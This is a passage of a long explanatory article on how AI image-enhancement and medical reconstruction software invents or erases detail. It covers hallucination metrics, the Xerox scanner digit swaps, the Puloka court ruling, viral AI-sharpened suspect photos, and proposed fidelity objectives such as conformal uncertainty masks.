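The patches with extrinsic hallucinations matched the measurement better than the ordinary restorations did, but their error against the true image was nearly twice as large. A check based only on the match with the measurement would therefore have favoured the false patches.

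Kim and colleagues also trained detectors that need no true image, and report that these can recognise some of the errors real restorers make. This is compatible with the argument about the smudged digit, because a detector can learn which shapes are rare in brains or typical of faulty restoration, but it can't identify a false detail that looks just like a real one.

In another comparison, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all gave better scores to sharp restorations with false content than to slightly blurred pictures with the right content. Kim and colleagues propose a measure that compares the true and restored images patch by patch and gives more weight to the patches that differ most. With this measure, the chance of rating a picture with false details worse than one without them rose by 25 percentage points.

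### Checking a scan patch by patch

*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also uses small patches, because a false detail a few millimetres wide hardly affects the score for a whole scan. The method compares each restored patch with the same patch from a full-quality scan. Kc, Zeng and colleagues work at the US Food and Drug Administration, but the paper gives their own views, not the agency's policy.

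The software separates each patch into patterns of different fineness, from broad shading to sharp edges, and calculates how well the restored and reference patches agree at each level, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The broad shading almost always agrees, and the finest level is mostly noise, which never does. The software therefore looks for the level at which agreement drops below a set value, which was 0.5 for CT scans. If agreement drops at too coarse a level, it flags the patch. Kc and colleagues decided what counts as too coarse by examining patches with known errors, such as false plaque-like spots. The method then also flagged other kinds of errors, including blood vessels that were not there.

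In one test, two neural networks enlarged 188 CT images fourfold, and the software checked 12,032 patches from each network's output. The images resembled the networks' training images. The table includes bicubic enlargement, a fixed formula that fills in new pixels by smoothing between the recorded ones.

| Method | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic enlargement | 33.85 | 0.904 | 36.8% |
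| SRGAN | 36.74 | 0.945 | 3.7% |
| SR-WGAN | 39.93 | 0.970 | 4.2% |

SR-WGAN has clearly better PSNR and SSIM than SRGAN, but the software flagged slightly more of its patches. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra flags may be false alarms. On images with sharper processing than the training data, the share of flagged patches rose to 6.5% for SRGAN and 7.5% for SR-WGAN. The method also misses some visible errors, although it often catches them in a neighbouring slice of the same scan. It needs a full-quality scan for comparison, so a hospital or regulator can use it to assess a restorer in advance, but not to check a new patient's restored image when no such scan exists.

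The strangest result is that bicubic enlargement, a formula that only smooths between pixels, has the highest hallucination rate by far. On everyday photographs, however, it averaged 4.67 out of 5 on the Hallucination Score, better than any of the learned restorers. The two measures disagree because the Hallucination Score deliberately ignores blur, while Kc and colleagues count the loss of real structures as well as the addition of false ones. They include losses because a lesion that disappears from a scan can matter as much as one that appears.

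Both choices are defensible, but a single rate that combines lost and invented detail can mislead anyone who uses it to choose a restorer. By this measure, SRGAN is about ten times better than bicubic enlargement, and it does preserve far more of the real structure. But one of its remaining errors turned a single loop of bowel into two, and the result looked normal until somebody compared it with the full-quality scan. A radiologist would at least have seen that the bicubic version was blurred.

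## When enhanced images are used as evidence or for diagnosis

Anyone can see that a blurred image is a poor record. A clerk who can't read a digit checks the original, and a radiologist who can't make out a vessel may order another scan. Software that replaces the blur with a sharp guess removes this warning, so if the guess is wrong, nobody has a reason to check it. Courts and doctors mostly care about the things in the picture, such as a face or a tumour, so a "faithful" image here is one that shows those things accurately.

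### Scanners that changed numbers

In 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, discovered that Xerox office scanners were changing numbers. On one building plan, three rooms were labelled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. In the scan, all three were labelled 14.13. In a table of costs, a 65 became an 85.

The cause was a compression method called JBIG2. The software cut each page into small patches, most containing one character, and looked for patches that were nearly alike. To save space, it stored one of them and used it in place of the others. If a small 6 looked enough like an 8 elsewhere on the page, the scan showed an 8. The substitute was sharp, so it looked as trustworthy as the digits around it. Xerox at first pointed to a warning about character substitution at the lowest quality setting, then confirmed that a software fault affected higher settings too, and released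 a patch.

These Xerox scanners had no neural network, and their engineers were trying to make files small rather than pages attractive. A system can therefore introduce false detail even if nobody designed it to produce pleasing images, as long as it fills in doubtful measurements with sharp, typical detail.

Suppose a page has 1,000 small digits, 50 of which scan badly. One scanner leaves those 50 blurred, and a clerk looks them up. Another replaces each with its best guess and gets 45 right. The second page looks better and every digit is readable, but the clerk would have to check all 1,000 to find the 5 wrong ones. Kriesel's building plan contained a clue, because rooms of visibly different sizes were labelled with the same area, but a column of costs may contain no such clue.

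### Washington v. Puloka

In 2021 a confrontation outside a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, ended in a shooting that killed three people. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder, and he argued that he had fired in self-defence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on a phone. The original clip was already in evidence, but the defence also wanted to use a sharper version, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence* (2024). Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka* reports that the defence said the video would show Puloka trying to calm the situation before he had to shoot.

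Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and film-maker, made the sharper version. He told the court that he had no forensic training. He found the clip blurred and blocky, so he ran it through an AI tool from Topaz Labs, a Texas company that sells to film studios, and then through an Adobe program. He enhanced seven videos in all, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*. Topaz Labs recommends against using its AI tools for legal purposes.

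The prosecution's expert, Grant Fredericks, teaches video analysis at the FBI National Academy. He testified that the new version had 16 times as many pixels, or four times as many in each direction. The software had also removed information, added new information, and altered shapes and colours.

One of his objections concerned the blockiness that Racherbaeumer had tried to fix. A phone saves space by storing some frames of a video in full and predicting others from the frames around them. The blocks are traces of this compression, and they help an analyst work out which frames were stored in full and which were predicted, and so how far to trust a detail in any one of them. The enhancement made that analysis impossible.

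On 29 March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version. Washington courts use the *Frye* test, which requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted by the relevant experts. McCullough decided that these experts were forensic video analysts, and found that they had not reviewed or accepted the tool and could not reproduce its results. Racherbaeumer couldn't say whether any forensic video analysts used it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, he also agreed that the algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

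The court also found that the video failed the state's requirement that expert evidence be reliable and helpful, and that its value did not justify the risk of unfair prejudice. Greenberg Traurig adds that the judge expected a long "trial within a trial" about how the software worked.

The court did not have to find a particular false detail to rely on any of these reasons. That was sensible, because nobody had a sharper recording to compare with the enhanced one. But general acceptance is an imperfect safeguard. Forensic analysts might one day accept a tool because it makes few errors on average, and a low average error is weak evidence that the tool shows a person's hand in the right place in a particular frame.

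The ruling came from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it. The University of Colorado Boulder reports that lawyers are increasingly submitting real videos enhanced with AI, and that some judges allow them while others don't. Sandra Ristovska, a researcher there, worries about fairness because not every party can afford the technology.

### Unfinished rules for AI evidence

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the US federal rules, has spent three years on AI. Its chair, Furman (2026), explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that federal courts already require expert witnesses to use reliable methods, including any AI they rely on. The main gap is that a witness who merely "pressed the button" may not count as an expert, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies.

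In August 2025 the committee published a draft Rule 707 to close the gap. The rule would require a machine's output to meet the standards for experts if the same output would count as expert testimony from a person. Some public commenters thought there was no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the problem was already affecting criminal cases.

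The committee's redraft of May 2026 is stricter. The party offering the evidence would have to notify the other side and, ordinarily, provide an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced it. A note to the draft suggests that judges consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. The enhanced video in *Puloka* would have been hard to defend on either point.

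The committee then decided to hold the redraft until technology experts had discussed it in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

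A second draft, on deepfakes, would require a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" to present some evidence of this. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding this draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with the problem.

The second draft is hard to apply to enhanced video because deciding whether the whole clip is authentic may not settle the dispute. Both sides may agree that the shooting was real and that the clip came from a real phone, and disagree only about whether the lens captured the dark shape in somebody's hand or the software added it.

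Phones that add detail when they take a picture raise a harder problem than *Puloka*, where the jury could still see the original clip. If a phone saves only its enhanced version, there may be no original to compare it with, and the owner may not know that the phone enhanced anything. The redrafted Rule 707 defines AI broadly enough that it might cover such a camera. But the rule applies only to output that would count as expert testimony, and courts don't usually treat a snapshot that way.

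Lawyers also disagree about which existing rules could help. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School argues for using the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out statements made outside court. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reproduces Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. An officer who read out a number plate that an app had sharpened would pose a similar problem. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because its purpose is to let lawyers cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine software.

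The Canadian province of Ontario may move sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text of the rules was due in November 2026.

### Pictures of a suspect in Utah

Courts can hear from experts before a jury sees an enhanced picture, but the public has no similar process. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University in September 2025, the FBI released two grainy photographs of a person of interest and asked for help identifying him. Fox 13's *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* describes how some people thought the pictures were too blurry and used AI to "clean them up".

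PolitiFact compared the originals with versions made by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The man's shirt showed an American flag and what looked like an eagle. Grok's version replaced this design with a white patch with random shapes and changed the shape of his sunglasses. When another user asked for better quality, Grok produced a man who looked like Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan politician.

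The enhancement erased the shirt, which was probably a better clue than the face because a neighbour might recognise it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, still posted one of the Grok pictures on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect", and later added a note that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. A sharp video also circulated on X. According to Lead Stories' *FBI Did Not Release High Resolution Video Of Shooting Suspect* (2025), the person who posted it admitted making it with generative AI, which had introduced several false elements.

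These reports don't identify any innocent person whom the public accused because of the pictures. The danger was that people would look for the wrong face and shirt, and that someone who knew the real man would see the sharp version and decide it wasn't him.

Documentary magazine describes a case of that second error. Somebody used AI to enlarge a distant, low-quality video of Ghislaine Maxwell, the convicted associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Social media users compared the result with other photographs and argued that differences in the face proved the woman in the video was somebody else. The software may have created those differences.

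### Pictures of two shootings in Minneapolis

In January 2026, a masked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in Minneapolis. Within hours, people were sharing a picture that appeared to show his bare face. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, explains that they had asked Grok to remove the mask from a still of an eyewitness video, and that experts warn AI can't reveal the face underneath.

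A mask is harder to undo than a blur because no light from the covered part of the face reaches the camera. The visible part may narrow the possibilities a little, but the software has to fill in the mouth and jaw from its prior assumptions about faces. It can produce a likely face, but millions of likely faces would fit the visible part.

Tuquero (2026) reports in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* that posts nevertheless attached a name to the invented face. The man they named owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and had nothing to do with the shooting. An invented face can match a real person by chance, especially when very many people are looking for a match.

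Later that month, federal agents in the same city shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive-care nurse. Someone used Gemini, Google's AI system, to sharpen a very blurry frame from a video of the struggle. *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti* (Thompson, 2026) lists faults in the sharpened image, including an agent with no head and no hands.

Other video evidence showed that Pretti had been holding a phone. But *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) found people using the sharpened picture to claim that he had a handgun. People who blamed the agents used the picture too. AFP reports that it appeared in the US Senate during a speech by Democratic senator Dick Durbin. Both groups took it for a clearer view of the event.

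This case complicates the idea that visible flaws protect viewers, because the picture spread despite an obvious flaw, a missing head. One explanation is that people were looking at the hand and the gun, and a flaw elsewhere in the frame didn't make them doubt those details. Blur is a better warning because it covers the doubtful detail itself. Anyone who looked at the original frame to see what was in Pretti's hand could tell only that the picture didn't show it clearly.

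Another edited picture of Pretti is closer to what a camera that favours attractive pictures would produce. The news channel MS NOW broadcast an AI-altered version of his official portrait with broader shoulders. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) reports that the channel had found the picture online and hadn't realised it had been edited. Critics accused the channel of making him "appear more handsome". The change misled nobody about who he was, but it gave people a reason to distrust the channel's other pictures.

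### Adding and removing tumours

Medical researchers encountered the problem earlier and could measure it. For *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), a team in Montreal, deliberately built software that would add tumours to brain scans or remove them. They were studying *image translation*, which turns one kind of scan into another so that the patient doesn't need both. Their software turned FLAIR images into T1 images, two kinds of MRI scan that show the same tissue with different contrast.

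They tested three training methods. CycleGAN, the least constrained, doesn't need both scans of the same patient. One network translates the image, while a second learns to distinguish the translations from real T1 images. The first trains until the second can't tell them apart, so training rewards realism. If the real T1 images in training contain no tumours, a tumour in a translated image helps the second network identify it as a translation, so the first network learns to remove the tumour.

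As a safeguard, CycleGAN requires a reverse translation to recover the original FLAIR image. But the network can satisfy this requirement by hiding the necessary information in the T1 image, so recovering the tumour in the FLAIR image doesn't prove that a doctor could see it in the T1 image.

The team used 1,700 synthetic brain images, half with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They trained each of the three methods 11 times, varying the share of T1 training images with tumours from 0% to 100%. A separate network then classified each translated test image as showing a tumour or not. If the translations had been faithful, these classifications would not have depended on the training mix. With CycleGAN, the share of images classified as showing tumours rose as tumours became more common in training.

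The third method minimised the pixel-by-pixel error and had no realism test. It was the most consistent of the three, and failed badly only when its training images contained no tumours. It handled healthy brains even when trained only on images with tumours, probably because those images contain plenty of healthy tissue.

The team called the experiment a "caricature". Nobody would deliberately build a hospital system from tumour-free scans, and the network that judged the results was only 80% accurate. But a rare disease can be absent from the training set, just as the tumours were. Software may then translate it into something more common, and the resulting scan will look normal.

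### Small changes and large errors

A full MRI scan is slow because the scanner builds an image from many separate measurements, called lines, and takes them at a fixed rate. Measuring only some lines saves time, and software then reconstructs the image. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) tested how easily six neural networks that do this for MRI or CT could go wrong on ordinary scans.

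Let *x* be the true image, *A* the scanner and *f* the network. The scanner records *y* = *Ax*, and the network's picture is *f*(*y*). The researchers looked for a small change *r* to the true image that makes the following score as high as possible:

½ |*f*(*y* + *Ar*) − *f*(*y*)|² − (λ/2) |*r*|²

The first term is the change in the network's picture, and the second is a penalty for making *r* large, weighted by λ. The software starts with a random *r* and adjusts it step by step to raise the score. The researchers stopped it early when they wanted milder changes.

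Deep MRI is a network that reconstructs images of the heart. The strongest change to the true image distorted the reconstruction so badly that any doctor would have rejected it. The mildest change was invisible in the true image, but it produced false structures in the reconstruction that a doctor could have believed.

A second test added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the scans, as stand-ins for a small tumour. Deep MRI preserved them, although its training images contained nothing like them. Ell-50, a CT network that had been trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost them completely. This was a severe test for Ell-50, but nothing in its output showed that anything was missing.

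The third test gave the networks more measurements than they had been trained on. Deep MRI improved, three other networks got worse, and one stayed about the same. A hospital that ran slower scans to collect more measurements as a precaution could therefore have ended up with worse images.

Antun and colleagues compared each network with an established method that uses no neural network, and the established method handled the same changes well. But they acknowledged that their search finds the worst cases, which may be rare in practice. According to *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, Darestani and colleagues later found that traditional methods are also sensitive to such changes, and that the networks were more robust.

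### What radiologists saw in the fastMRI challenge

The 2020 fastMRI challenge gave research groups real brain scans with most of the lines removed to reconstruct, rather than searching for worst cases. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2020) describes 19 submissions from eight groups. The organisers ranked the submissions by their SSIM scores against the full scans, using 894 scans. Six radiologists then compared the top three in each part of the challenge with the full scans on six cases, without knowing which team had made which picture.

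In the 2019 challenge, the radiologists ranked submissions by overall image quality, according to *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (2020). For 2020, the organisers changed the criterion to how well each submission showed the disease compared with the full scan, so the ranking depended on how accurately an image represented the patient rather than how good it looked.

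| Scans | Lines measured | SSIM of the three finalists | Radiologists' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens scanners | a quarter | 0.959 to 0.964 | in some cases, little difference in how well they showed disease |
| Siemens scanners | an eighth | 0.942 to 0.952 | several found none acceptable |
| Other makers' scanners | a quarter | 0.913 to 0.940 | several found none acceptable |

In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also received the best rating from the radiologists. But SSIM was a poor guide to whether the best finalist was good enough. The winning team's score fell by only 0.012 between the first row and the second, even though several radiologists rejected every picture in the second row. Another team lost about 0.3, or 25 times as much, for showing the empty air around the head as black instead of noisy, a difference with no clinical importance.

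The radiologists also found structures that were not in the full scans. One reconstruction had a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the measurement. Another had a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. In some cases the software turned an abnormality into a normal structure, such as a vessel or a brain fold. These pictures had high SSIM scores, and Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic method that would have caught the errors. Most leading systems included a step that ties the image to the measured data, but that step did not prevent false structures.

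The most likely error from a learned prior is turning disease into normal anatomy, because most tissue in most scans is normal. This error is also the hardest to notice. The radiologists in the challenge had the full scan for comparison, but a hospital that uses the faster method doesn't make one.

### How far the medical systems have improved

Image reconstruction had already improved somewhat by 2020. In the 2019 knee-scan challenge, every submission missed some disease when it had only an eighth of the lines of scan data. Later tests found that knee scans reconstructed by machine learning from a quarter of the lines were interchangeable with full scans for clinical purposes. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* reports that the newer systems allow faster scans or higher accuracy than the best earlier method.

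It is harder to say how often current systems invent or lose structures. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) still calls hallucination a critical concern, and higher SSIM scores would not establish how often such errors occur. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration developed sFRC, a patch-by-patch check, in response to the shortage of tests for them.

*Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a systematic review, warns that too much smoothing can imitate the "charcoal sign", a smudged dark area that suggests cancer in one part of the prostate. It can also hide a small tumour near the edge of the gland. Even accurate noise reduction can cause false alarms by revealing some artefacts that the noise had hidden.

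The review also states that hallucination and instability are inevitable in many cases, but the number of such cases depends on how many lines the scanner measures, which the hospital controls. The review recommends similar caution with both learned and conventional methods of speeding up scans.

### Reasons to enhance images anyway

The strongest argument for learned reconstruction is that patients benefit from shorter scans. Measuring a quarter of the lines could cut an eight-minute scan to about two minutes. More people can then use the same machine, and each has to lie still for less time. Movement during a long scan also spoils the image, so the alternative to a fast scan is often another imperfect image or no scan at all.

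Radiologists are also better placed than most viewers to spot errors. They know the patient's history and usually have several kinds of scan of the same area, so a vessel that appears in only one of them should arouse suspicion. But in the HalluGen study, two experts did no better than chance at picking out restored brain scans with deliberate errors. Radiologists can do more to catch errors if the software also provides an uncertainty map, which shows where it is uncertain.

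Investigators can similarly use an enhanced picture as a suggestion to test against other evidence. Suppose software sharpens a seven-character number plate, and each character has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the whole plate is right about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). That would be a weak basis for a conviction but a very good lead. The police can look up the plate, and if it belongs to a green van but the video shows a red hatchback, they know the software got at least one character wrong.

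This works only if people know that the number came from enhancement. Resch warns in *Digital Parallel Construction* that US police increasingly use AI to generate leads without telling the defence or mentioning it in their reports. A defence lawyer who doesn't know about the enhancement can't ask what the original showed. The lead may also shape later evidence. If detectives show a witness a sharpened face before a line-up, the witness may remember that face instead of the one they saw, and sincerely identify the wrong man.

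## How to write a fidelity objective

Most of the failures described so far came from software that met its goal. San Francisco's grey skies were close to correct by the usual measure for white balance, and restorers trained to raise one quality score raised it while their pictures got worse. A fidelity objective is a training goal or constraint that ties the output to what the camera measured or to what was there. Several exist, and some come with a proof. To choose well among them, an engineer first needs to decide what the picture should be faithful to, who will use it, and which scenes it has to get right.

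### Faithful to what, for whom, and on which scenes

On 9 September 2020, a camera faithful to the colours of objects would have shown a grey sky, one faithful to the light would have shown an orange sky, and one faithful to what people saw would have shown something in between. Telling an engineer to "make the colours accurate" doesn't specify which of these to build.

The user matters because the same error can be harmless to one person and serious to another. Iagaru and colleagues give the example of a feature that doesn't strictly fit the data. Such a feature may be unacceptable to someone measuring from the picture but still help a doctor reach a diagnosis.

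The choice of scenes is easiest to overlook, because a training objective is nearly always an average, and an average gives rare scenes almost no weight. Suppose a phone takes 10,000 pictures, ten of them under wildfire smoke. Its colour differs from what its owner wants by 1.5 degrees in ordinary light and 30 degrees in smoke, so the average error is 1.53 degrees. Reducing the error in all ten smoke pictures to 1.5 degrees would lower the average by less than 0.03 degrees. The engineers could lower it more by ignoring the smoke and taking 0.03 degrees off every other picture.

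One remedy is to sort the scenes into groups and train on the worst group:

minimise the largest of (average error in group 1, average error in group 2, …)

This objective counts only the smoke pictures until their error falls to that of the rest. Ordinary pictures may get slightly worse as a result, and the method protects only the groups someone has listed. A list written for a moon mode before August 2026 might well have left out the eclipsed sun.

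### Least distortion

The simplest objective asks for the smallest average squared difference between the restored picture, *x̂*, and the true one, *x*:

minimise the average of |*x̂* − *x*|²

This method is guaranteed to have the lowest possible average squared error on scenes like those in training. Its well-known failure is blur, such as the pale grey strokes beside the smudged 3.

That blur is a rough warning, but only where the likely scenes differ. If one wall in a thousand has a hairline crack in a given spot, and the measurement doesn't show it, the least-error picture contains the crack at a thousandth of its strength, too faint for anyone to see. The moon's craters, by contrast, never change, so averaging the likely moons doesn't blur them, and a least-error network trained only on pictures of the real moon could draw sharp craters on a blurred picture of it.

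### Consistency with the measurement

A different approach is to rule out any picture that contradicts the sensor. Software takes the restored picture, applies the same blur, shrinking and other losses as the camera, and compares the result with the actual measurement, *y*. If *A* stands for those losses, the picture passes when

|*A*(*x̂*) − *y*| ≤ the largest difference that noise could cause

*Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (2022) argues that a restored picture should be consistent with the measurement. When there is no noise, the true scene must reproduce the measurement exactly, so a picture that doesn't reproduce it can't be the true scene. The paper also notes that many earlier publications on restoration did not report consistency, perhaps because their authors took it for granted.

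The earlier example, in which the sensor records only the average of two pixels, shows the weakness of the test. Suppose the average is 5 and noise is negligible.

| Restored pixels | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | passes |
| 0 and 10 | 5 | passes |
| 9 and 1 | 5 | passes |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | fails |

The passing pictures show a flat surface, an edge that brightens to the right, and an edge that brightens to the left. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) describes the general form of this problem by splitting a picture into a part that the measurement determines reliably and a null component that has to come from a prior. For example, the pair 9 and 1 splits into 5 and 5, which the sensor measured, plus a null component of 4 and −4.

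The split suggests a way to build consistency into a network. *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (Haltmeier and Hwang, 2026) discusses *null-space networks*, which start from a plain estimate that fits the measurement and may change only what the sensor can't detect. If the plain estimate for two pixels is 5 and 5, and the network proposes 9 and 3, the average would rise from 5 to 6. The software separates the proposed change, 4 and −2, into a shift of 1 in both pixels and a difference of 3 and −3. It discards the shift and keeps the difference, giving 8 and 2. An ordinary network that adjusts a finished estimate has no such restriction and will generally break consistency.

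Other systems enforce consistency by alternating between two steps. In the *plug-and-play* method that Zilberstein and colleagues use, one step moves the picture closer to the measurement and the next runs a learned denoiser over it. The result is a compromise between the measurement and the prior, whereas a null-space network can't override the measurement.

Haltmeier and Hwang also discuss a stronger guarantee that, as noise approaches zero, the output of a suitable null-space network converges on the true scene. But this covers only a restricted class of scenes, in effect those that the finished system would produce from a perfect measurement. A network that always turns an average of 5 into 8 and 2 will be exactly right when the scene was 8 and 2, but it will give the same output, with the same confidence, when the scene was 2 and 8.

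Lunar texture can pass the test in the same way. If the bright and dark specks inside each recorded pixel average to the recorded value, blurring and shrinking the enhanced moon reproduces the blurry moon the phone captured. The flat grey square in the Reddit test could also gain craters and still pass if its average stayed the same grey.

Iagaru and colleagues produced this kind of error with handwritten digits. They blurred and shrank the digits, then trained three copies of a network to restore them, one without added noise and two with different amounts. They left every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. The copy trained without noise restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, including the 1s, 3s and 4s. The copy trained with the most noise produced the most false digits. It turned one 4 into a clear 9 that was consistent with the blurry input.

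They also proved that this problem is unavoidable for a restorer whose outputs always look realistic, fit the measurement, and hardly vary from one run to the next. If two clearly different scenes could have produced the same measurement, such a restorer will put a false detail into at least one scene that fits it. For example, suppose the only real two-pixel scenes are (0, 10) and (10, 0), and both give the same measurement. A system that always outputs (0, 10) will reverse the edge whenever the scene is (10, 0). Adding noise during training to make the restorer steadier doesn't prevent these errors. The remedy is to take a better measurement or give up one of the three properties.

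Consistency with the data is still worth requiring. Haltmeier and Hwang call hallucinations that contradict the data "unacceptable", because the data are the only information about this particular scene, but they accept that some hallucinations consistent with the data are unavoidable. The requirement assumes the engineer knows *A*. Kc and colleagues point out that developers of medical software may lack the full description of a scanner that such calculations need. Similarly, a phone maker knows its own lens but not how hazy the scene was or how much the user's hand shook.

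Requiring a picture to be consistent with the raw image also may not constrain its white balance. A camera that turns an orange sky grey divides each of the three colour channels by a known number. Multiplying by the same numbers brings the orange back, so the grey picture is consistent with the raw image as long as the camera treats these gains as part of the conversion. The picture can then meet the constraint and still show a grey sky on the screen, which was the complaint in 2020.

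### Preferences formed with the evidence in view

Human judgement can cover what a formula leaves out, if the people judging have something to compare the picture with. The objective is then

maximise *r*(*x̂*, evidence)

where *r* is a scorer trained on people's choices, and the evidence is either the blurry input or the true scene. The input-aware reward model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and OPPO used the blurry input. There is no theorem behind this objective. Its support is the measured agreement between the scorer and human raters, which may fall when restorers start producing errors that the raters never saw.

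Raters need to see the true scene to catch a false detail that fits the blurry input. This comparison is possible only during training, because a phone has no record of the true scene to give the scorer.

The wording of the question matters as much. Asking "Which picture is better?" leads people to mix accuracy with taste, as the photographer's white-balance labels did. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models* (Adame, Csillag and Goedert, 2025) suggests a narrower task, in which a person marks every place where the restored picture differs from the true one. People will still overlook some differences and dismiss others as unimportant, but they no longer have to weigh attractiveness against accuracy.

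For an orange sky, the equivalent would be to ask someone standing under it to adjust the picture until it matched the view. They wouldn't have to rely on memory, but their eyes would be adapted to the orange light, which would still affect how the picture looked on a bright screen.

### Calibrated uncertainty

Software can mark where its answer is doubtful instead of presenting the whole picture with equal confidence. A common approach gives each pixel a range of possible values. The two pixels with an average of 5 would each get a range of 0 to 10. Adame and colleagues argue that people find a picture made of ranges hard to interpret, so their method produces a mask showing which parts of an ordinary picture can be trusted.

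Their software first restores the same small image several times with a model that makes random choices, and measures how much each spot varies between versions. It then marks as reliable every spot that varies less than a threshold, *t*. This alone is only a plausible guess, since a false detail may appear in every version. They choose *t* using *conformal prediction*, a family of statistical methods that use errors on held-out examples to set a limit on future errors.

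They take *n* photographs whose sharp originals they have, restore shrunken copies, and find the worst error inside the trusted area of each. The error at any spot runs from 0 to 3. They then choose the largest *t* for which

(sum of the *n* worst errors + 3) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the error they are willing to accept. The added 3 allows for the next picture being as bad as possible. With 400 photographs and α = 0.1, the worst errors can add up to 37.1, an average of 0.093. With only 29 photographs, the added 3 uses up the entire allowance, so the software can trust only areas with no error at all.

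The result is a guarantee that the worst error in the trusted area, averaged over new pictures of the same kind, is at most α. It holds for any restoration model, including one that the user can use only through a company's website, and for any measure of variation, although a poor measure leaves less of the picture to trust. If 100 of the 400 photographs had also been in the model's training data, the limit would rise only from 0.1 to about 0.133.

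In one published example, people marked the differences, so an error was either 1 or 0, and α was 0.187. This guarantees that, on average, at most 18.7% of pictures have any marked difference inside the trusted area. The untrusted areas contained real mismatches in colour, texture or lighting, but they were large, and a warning that covers much of the picture is of little use to its owner.

Adame and colleagues blurred the restored and true images before comparing them, so that an edge a pixel or two out of place hardly counted. This let their mask mark more of each picture as trustworthy. But the blur in their examples was as much as 64 pixels wide, and a blur that wide also hides the difference between a correct small word and a wrong one, so the mask can mark the wrong word as trustworthy.

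The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose 980 of 1,000 pictures each have a worst error of 0.05 in the trusted area, and the other 20, all of an eclipse, each have a worst error of 2.5. The average worst error is 0.099, so the system meets a limit of 0.1 even though every eclipse picture has a large error in its trusted area. If the calibration photographs included no eclipses, even the guarantee on the average could fail. Calibrating separately for each kind of scene would help, but it requires enough true images of each.

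True images are often expensive or impossible to get. *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (2025) proposes estimating the error from the noisy measurements instead, using Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimate. On denoising and deblurring, its results were comparable to calibration with true images. The method is useful only where the measurement contains at least a trace of the detail.

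### Leaving blur where the data run out

Once software has an estimate of its own uncertainty, it can decline to guess. A simple rule is to leave an area blurred when

chance that the detail is wrong × cost of a wrong detail > cost of leaving blur

The smudged digit is a 3 with probability 0.6. If looking up a blurred digit takes a clerk one minute and correcting a wrong one later takes ten, printing a 3 creates 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes of work on average and leaving the blur creates one, so the software should leave it. With these times, it should print a digit only when the chance of error is below 10%. A wrong guess about leaves in a holiday picture does almost no harm, so the same rule favours filling them in.

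If the probabilities are right, this rule has the lowest average loss. Blur also limits the worst-case error, because 5 and 5 is halfway between the two extreme answers, 0 and 10 or 10 and 0. Iagaru and colleagues found that a diffusion model for satellite images often did this on small patches, predicting values near the middle of the possible scenes and "effectively abstaining from producing sharp images". On brain scans, the output of the network they tested usually matched neither of the two possible scenes.

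Google's zoom doesn't enhance people, and PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) confirms that this is still true of the newer phone. The rule is easy to explain to a customer, but it doesn't depend on how much detail the lens recorded, so the phone enhances an unreadable sign but not the well-lit face in front of it.

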